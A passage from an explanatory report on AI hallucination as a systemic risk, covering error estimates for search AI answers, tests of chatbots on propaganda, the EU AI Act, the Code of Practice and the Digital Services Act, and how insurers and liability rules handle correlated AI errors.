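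But most searches don't produce an AI answer. Xu and colleagues saw one on 13.7% of trending searches, although the share was 65% for searches phrased as questions. Using the 13.7%, the calculation is:

570 million searches × 13.7% with an AI answer × 9% wrong ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

This estimate assumes that trending searches in the United States resemble all searches worldwide, and that Google gets everyday questions wrong as often as SimpleQA's deliberately difficult ones. The second assumption probably makes the estimate too high. If only 1% of everyday answers were wrong, there would be about 780,000 wrong answers an hour.

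Seven million wrong answers an hour, spread over Google's 2.5 billion users, is about one per person every two weeks. The hourly figure sounds alarming partly because Google is so large.

The total also counts a wrong date in a pub quiz the same as wrong advice about a head injury. If one wrong answer in ten affected a decision that mattered, there would be 700,000 such cases an hour, compared with 700 if the share were one in 10,000. Audits can't measure that share because they examine only the answers, not what readers do with them. They also can't show how many readers believed an answer, or whether those readers would otherwise have found something better or worse.

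### Compared with ordinary search results

The Decoder argues that AI Overviews should be judged by whether people end up with more correct information than they would without them. An experiment by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, offers a partial comparison. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one that asked neutrally whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

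In an NPR test, six chatbots with web access debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%), but a page counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a user could still have clicked a bad link on a page that passed. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for many of the failures.

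The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of the stories for which they appeared. AI answers are therefore not consistently better or worse than ordinary search, and the result depends heavily on the product. The test covers deliberate propaganda, where the chatbot has to reject a falsehood already on the web, so it provides little evidence about facts that a model makes up.

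### Do people open the sources?

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who saw AI answers in search said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

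Press coverage of the institute's *Digital News Report 2026* gives two figures for how many people click through from chatbots to the original news source. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that 42% of chatbot users always or often do, while iMEdD Lab gives 4% of respondents. Both are probably right, since about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to a figure for active users, which makes it look as if hardly any of them check. Comparing the 4% with the 19% of respondents who click through from search engines has the same problem, because far more people use search engines.

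All of this evidence is self-reported. Better evidence comes from a randomized field experiment, cited by Xu and colleagues, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied with their searches. Some of those clicks didn't matter, since people don't need to open a website to confirm the height of a mountain, but users who open fewer websites also have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

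Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that search engines used to return documents and leave the judgment to the user, while a finished answer lets the user skip that judgment. This is fair, but it overstates how much judgment people exercised when they searched. Agnoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people look at as few as the first three to five results.

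There is less evidence on whether people notice errors. In the survey Simon describes, 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, but only 21% of users said they chose AI because it was more reliable than other sources. Most chose it for speed and ease. Trusting the answers would be reasonable if they were usually right, so the survey doesn't show that people are careless. Researchers could test whether people notice errors by inserting known ones into the answers, as a hospital could with draft notes.

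### When AI answers draw on AI-written pages

AI now writes some of the web pages that search-based answers draw on. In June 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites that use AI to generate content. Some of the sites posed as local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". The chatbots repeated a false story as fact in 152 of 570 answers (27%) and with a disclaimer in another 29, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

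The test proves that chatbots can repeat falsehoods from AI-written pages, but not that they often do. NewsGuard chose stories it knew were false, the models are more than two years old, and people planted the falsehoods deliberately. Chatbots could also repeat another model's accidental inventions, such as the fake references in published papers, but the test doesn't measure how often that happens.

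Corrections can reach chatbots by the same route. Abu-Fadel describes research in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Chatbots are therefore likely to be least reliable on obscure or very recent stories that no one has corrected yet.

### The five conditions in search

This use of AI meets the wide-reach condition more clearly than any other. Hacker and colleagues use the term "single-model" systemic risk for a failure in one widely adopted system, which can cause errors in many places at once. A fault in Google's AI Overviews can affect everyone who asks a similar question, even if other companies' models don't share it. But TechSpot notes that Google sometimes gives different answers to the same search seconds apart, so a fault won't necessarily give every user the same wrong answer.

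Most people don't consistently open the sources, and no colleague or opponent reviews what they read. Errors can also pass into professional work, as they apparently did when an English prosecutor took a nonexistent case from a web search. They can damage the sources too. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Such a loss of trust would be a collective harm of the kind Hacker and colleagues describe, but the survey measured only how people predicted they would react.

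Search differs most from courts, science and medicine in how easily errors can be corrected. Journals have to correct thousands of papers one by one, whereas a search company can change an answer for all its users at once. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. The switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 was a larger fix, which removed nearly five million wrong answers an hour under the assumptions of the scale example.

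The same switch made it harder for users to verify correct answers, so an update can also spread a new weakness to everyone at once. The company also has to learn about an error before it can fix it. NPR found the failures because it already had NewsGuard's fact-checks to compare the answers with, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Changing an answer doesn't help people who have already read the old one unless they search again.

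## Regulators and insurers: is hallucination treated as a systemic risk?

Bing withdrew its faulty AI summaries only after NPR found the errors. Two EU laws require some companies to look for such problems themselves, and both use the phrase "systemic risk". The AI Act applies it to the most capable models, while the Digital Services Act applies it to the most widely used platforms and search engines. Hallucination fits the Digital Services Act much better than the AI Act.

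### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues break the definition in Article 3(65) into three elements:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
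- It has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale "across the value chain", from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

Hallucination easily meets the third element. The Westlaw research tool that Magesh and colleagues tested appeared to run on GPT-4, so one company's model could hallucinate and mislead lawyers who use another company's product.

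The second element depends on what "market" means. If the word covers only commerce, a chatbot's false accusation against a private person may not count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading that includes the rights on which the EU builds its market, but concede that the wording does not settle the question. Errors in medicine and law also cost money, so widespread hallucination could probably meet this element on either reading.

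The first element is the hardest to meet because the most advanced models may hallucinate less than older ones. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to interpret this element.

| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Result for hallucination |
|---|---|
| The kind of risk | Excluded, because older and smaller models hallucinate too |
| The level of risk (probability combined with severity) | Included only if the most advanced models make the risk significantly greater |
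| Only that the risk comes from a capability they have, such as writing text | Included |

The first reading would also exclude cyberattacks, which older models can assist to some degree. The third conflicts with the European Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as going beyond ordinary text generation. Hacker and colleagues therefore conclude that the second reading prevails, although they would prefer a broader law.

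Under that reading, hallucination can still count as a systemic risk when error rates fall. Suppose an older model gets 10% of answers wrong and users act on 20% of those errors, so 2% of its answers mislead someone. A newer model gets only 4% wrong, but users act on 60% of its errors because its answers are so convincing. It then misleads someone with 2.4% of its answers, slightly more than the older model. Hacker and colleagues make this argument without numbers and call it a "narrow road" to including hallucination. The surveys of trust in AI answers don't settle whether people do rely on better models this much more.

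Another argument for treating hallucination as a systemic risk is that models share errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they can fail together less often. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both fail on 7.2% of questions. If each gets 5% wrong and the correlation is 0.5, both fail on 2.6%.

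Hacker and colleagues apply the definition more loosely to discrimination. They accept it as a systemic risk partly because advanced models have more users and inspire more trust, even though the evidence on whether bias grows with capability is mixed. The same reasoning would help to include hallucination. In both cases, the reasoning is weak because it relies on a model's popularity, while the definition depends on its capabilities. A less capable model inside most hospitals' note-taking software could do more harm than a leading model that few people use, but the definition would not cover it. A model could also lose its "most advanced" status when a rival overtakes it, yet still give the same wrong answers to the same users.

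### Does the Code of Practice cover hallucination?

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of developers of the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such developers.

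Legal scholars appear to disagree about how the Code treats hallucination. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) write in *Beyond Accuracy* that its list of systemic risks omits hallucination. Hacker and colleagues write that the Code "explicitly recognizes" hallucination as a potential systemic risk, but say elsewhere in the same paper that the Code sidelines it.

The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explains the disagreement. Appendix 1.4 names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

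- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Hallucination is not among the named systemic risks. One of them, harmful manipulation, means the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behavior, which does not describe an accidental error. But Appendix 1.3.2 lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model behaviors that could give rise to a systemic risk, and Appendix 1.1 mentions risks from "false content". Li and colleagues are therefore right about the named risks, but developers still have to consider hallucination, as Hacker and colleagues say.

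Under Measure 2.1, a developer must automatically include the four named risks on its list of systemic risks. It must also compile other possible risks, analyze their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. A developer could consider hallucination at this stage and reasonably conclude that it does not qualify, because the Code repeats the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

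If the developer did classify hallucination as systemic, it would have to write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. It could not proceed with the model unless it judged the risk acceptable. For risks outside the four that the Code names, developers have more freedom to define what is acceptable and may use criteria other than measurable levels of capability.

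Some of the Code's other criteria, including reach, chain reactions and difficulty of reversal, resemble the five conditions for systemic risk. Meeting these criteria can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but the risk must still be linked to advanced capabilities.

### High-risk uses

The AI Act also regulates systems according to what they are for. Article 9 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

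Hacker and colleagues conclude that providers can and must consider hallucination under Article 9, whether or not their model is among the most advanced. But a provider that tested note-taking software only for invented statements could meet its own threshold even if the software left out symptoms a doctor needed to know about.

However, Article 9 covers a limited set of uses. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps a judge research and interpret the law, but it generally excludes a law firm's research tool, even if that tool makes the same mistakes. It also excludes most general chatbots. Li and colleagues criticize this gap and give three examples of unregulated tasks: summarizing legal documents, advising on health and evaluating CVs. The last is a poor example because the list includes software that evaluates job candidates.

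Even where Article 9 covers a system, the provider assesses its own product. The duties described here do not require it to find out whether a competitor's product fails on the same cases, so a hospital's two approved systems could both fail on those cases.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The regulation took effect on July 27.

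The amendments postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by the European Parliament's research service.

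According to the same briefing, only formal EU standards can give developers a presumption that they comply with the law. The Commission has not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues mistakenly write that developers get this presumption by following the Code of Practice.

An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes, none of them to the definition of systemic risk. The EU therefore kept the definition's link to advanced capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues want it to drop. Two changes are relevant to hallucination. First, organizations that provide or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, which weakens a rule that might have improved checking. Second, the EU's AI Office gained stronger powers to demand information,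 evaluate models and fine developers.

### The Digital Services Act counts users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) selects services by size rather than technical capability. Any platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

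Several risk categories in the EU's Digital Services Act can cover hallucination, although the act does not name it. Hacker and colleagues classify false information about candidates or voting as a risk to elections, and false statements about individuals as a risk to fundamental rights. Public health is another category, so wrong medical answers could also count.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that only some of its EU users use web search. They argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to include in its assessment. If it does not, the same false statement could fall inside or outside the assessment depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering.

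The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request data on systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could also use it to find out how many people received a particular false answer and how many opened its sources, which audits of answers leave out.

These duties concern process, and the DSA sets no maximum error rate. Li and colleagues add that the law treats accuracy mainly as a technical indicator to inspect, so regulators have little basis for acting on answers that are accurate but misleading. The law also does not cover a specialist supplier with a few thousand hospitals or law firms as customers, because its service will never have 45 million users.

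The AI Act and the DSA could leave hallucination unassessed when a model is part of a large platform or search engine. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that, for such a model, meeting the DSA's duties should normally count as meeting the AI Act's, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This approach addresses hallucination only if the company's DSA assessment examines the model's errors as well as the service around it.

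### Why insurers fear one shared fault

Regulators can leave open whether hallucination is a systemic risk, but insurers need an answer to set their prices. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will see more than 135 in fewer than one year in a thousand, so it can charge a little over $1,000 per policy and keep a modest reserve.

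If the 1% is instead the chance of one shared fault that affects every customer, as in the example of the 100 hospitals, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

Real cases would fall between these extremes, and even a weak correlation matters. If *N* is the number of policies, *p* the chance of a claim and *r* the correlation between any two customers' claims, the standard deviation of the total, as a share of the expected total, is:

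√[(1 − *p*)/*p* × (1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*)]

The table uses a 1% chance of a claim.

| Policies | Spread if claims are independent | Spread if the correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 140% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% |

When claims are independent, an insurer can predict its total claims more accurately by selling more policies. But if the correlation between claims is just 0.01, additional policies soon stop helping much, and an insurer with a million customers faces almost the same relative uncertainty as one with 10,000.

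### Exclusions and cover

In late 2025, insurers began preparing to exclude AI claims. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, wrote optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which insurers could use from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A lawyer's bad advice normally falls under professional liability insurance, so the exclusions would not affect most of the errors described in court filings.

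The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file or the optional forms available to them, so neither shows how many customers have lost cover.

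Insurers and brokers gave the newspaper two kinds of reasons, one about correlated claims and the other about uncertainty. An executive at Aon, a large insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. An underwriter at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called language models too much of a black box.

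An uncertain claim rate and a shared fault are easy to confuse because they have similar effects on an insurer's accounts. Suppose claims are independent, but the insurer does not know whether the annual chance of a claim is 0.5% or 1.5%. With 10,000 policies, it will receive about 50 or about 150 claims a year, a far wider range than if it knew the rate was 1%. After a year or two, it will know which rate is right and can adjust its price. Experience helps much less with a rare shared fault, because the insurer would expect many years without one whether the annual chance was 1% or 0.1%.

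The wording of an exclusion hints at what worries the insurer. An insurer concerned only that a fault in one model could cause many claims at once could cap its total payments for that model's failures and still cover isolated mistakes. An exclusion for any use of AI also removes cover for a single clerk's mistake with a chatbot, which a concern about simultaneous claims cannot explain. Such broad wording suggests that insurers are unsure how to price AI errors at all. It also excludes copyright claims, deepfakes and other problems, so it is weak evidence about hallucination in particular.

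Other insurers do sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, introduced a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Insurers can price that kind of decline because someone has measured the chatbot's initial accuracy. But the policy might not pay for harm caused by one of the original 5% of wrong answers, since the chatbot would be performing as expected.

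These products show that some AI errors are insurable, at least for customers who let the insurer test their system and accept a limit on payments, but not that insurers could pay if one widely used model failed everywhere. An insurer can keep its exposure small by selling few policies or setting low limits, which leaves customers with the rest of the loss.

### What holding the user responsible can reach

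The main alternative is to hold the professional or business that uses the AI liable for its errors, as courts do when they fine lawyers for citing invented cases. This approach needs no definition of systemic risk, and it puts the duty to check on somebody who knows the task. Li and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 and rejected its argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

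This approach works when an identifiable person suffers a loss, discovers the cause and can claim against the business that relied on the AI. It works less well for someone who follows a chatbot's advice at home, because there is no professional or business between that person and the developer. When many small falsehoods reduce trust in a newspaper or a court, no one has an obvious claim. If a faulty update adds a few errors at each of 100 hospitals, each hospital may treat its errors as isolated, and none can fix the software.

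Claims against the developer could fill part of the gap, but the law on them is unsettled. Henrique Fabretti Moraes, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that if hallucination is inherent in language models, it is hard to separate a defect from expected behavior. But a model can avoid an error by declining to answer, so a court could ask whether the developer had a practical way to make it do so. Models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that some developers have one.

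The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to bring such claims over software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, so a patient harmed by a wrong dose might have a claim. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a company that lost a lawsuit because of an invented precedent.

Liability also gives each business no reason to care whether its errors coincide with those of other businesses. Suppose 100 firms can choose between a popular model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss and a less common one with a 1.2% chance. The expected loss is $10,000 with the popular model and $12,000 with the other, so every firm chooses the popular one. If the 1% risk comes from a single shared fault, their separate decisions create a 1% chance of a combined $100 million loss.

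An insurer that covered all 100 firms would have a reason to notice. It would see claims from every firm, while each firm would see only its own, and it could charge customers more for using the popular model or limit how many of them used it. If it excluded AI from its coverage, it would have neither the claims data nor a reason to notice.
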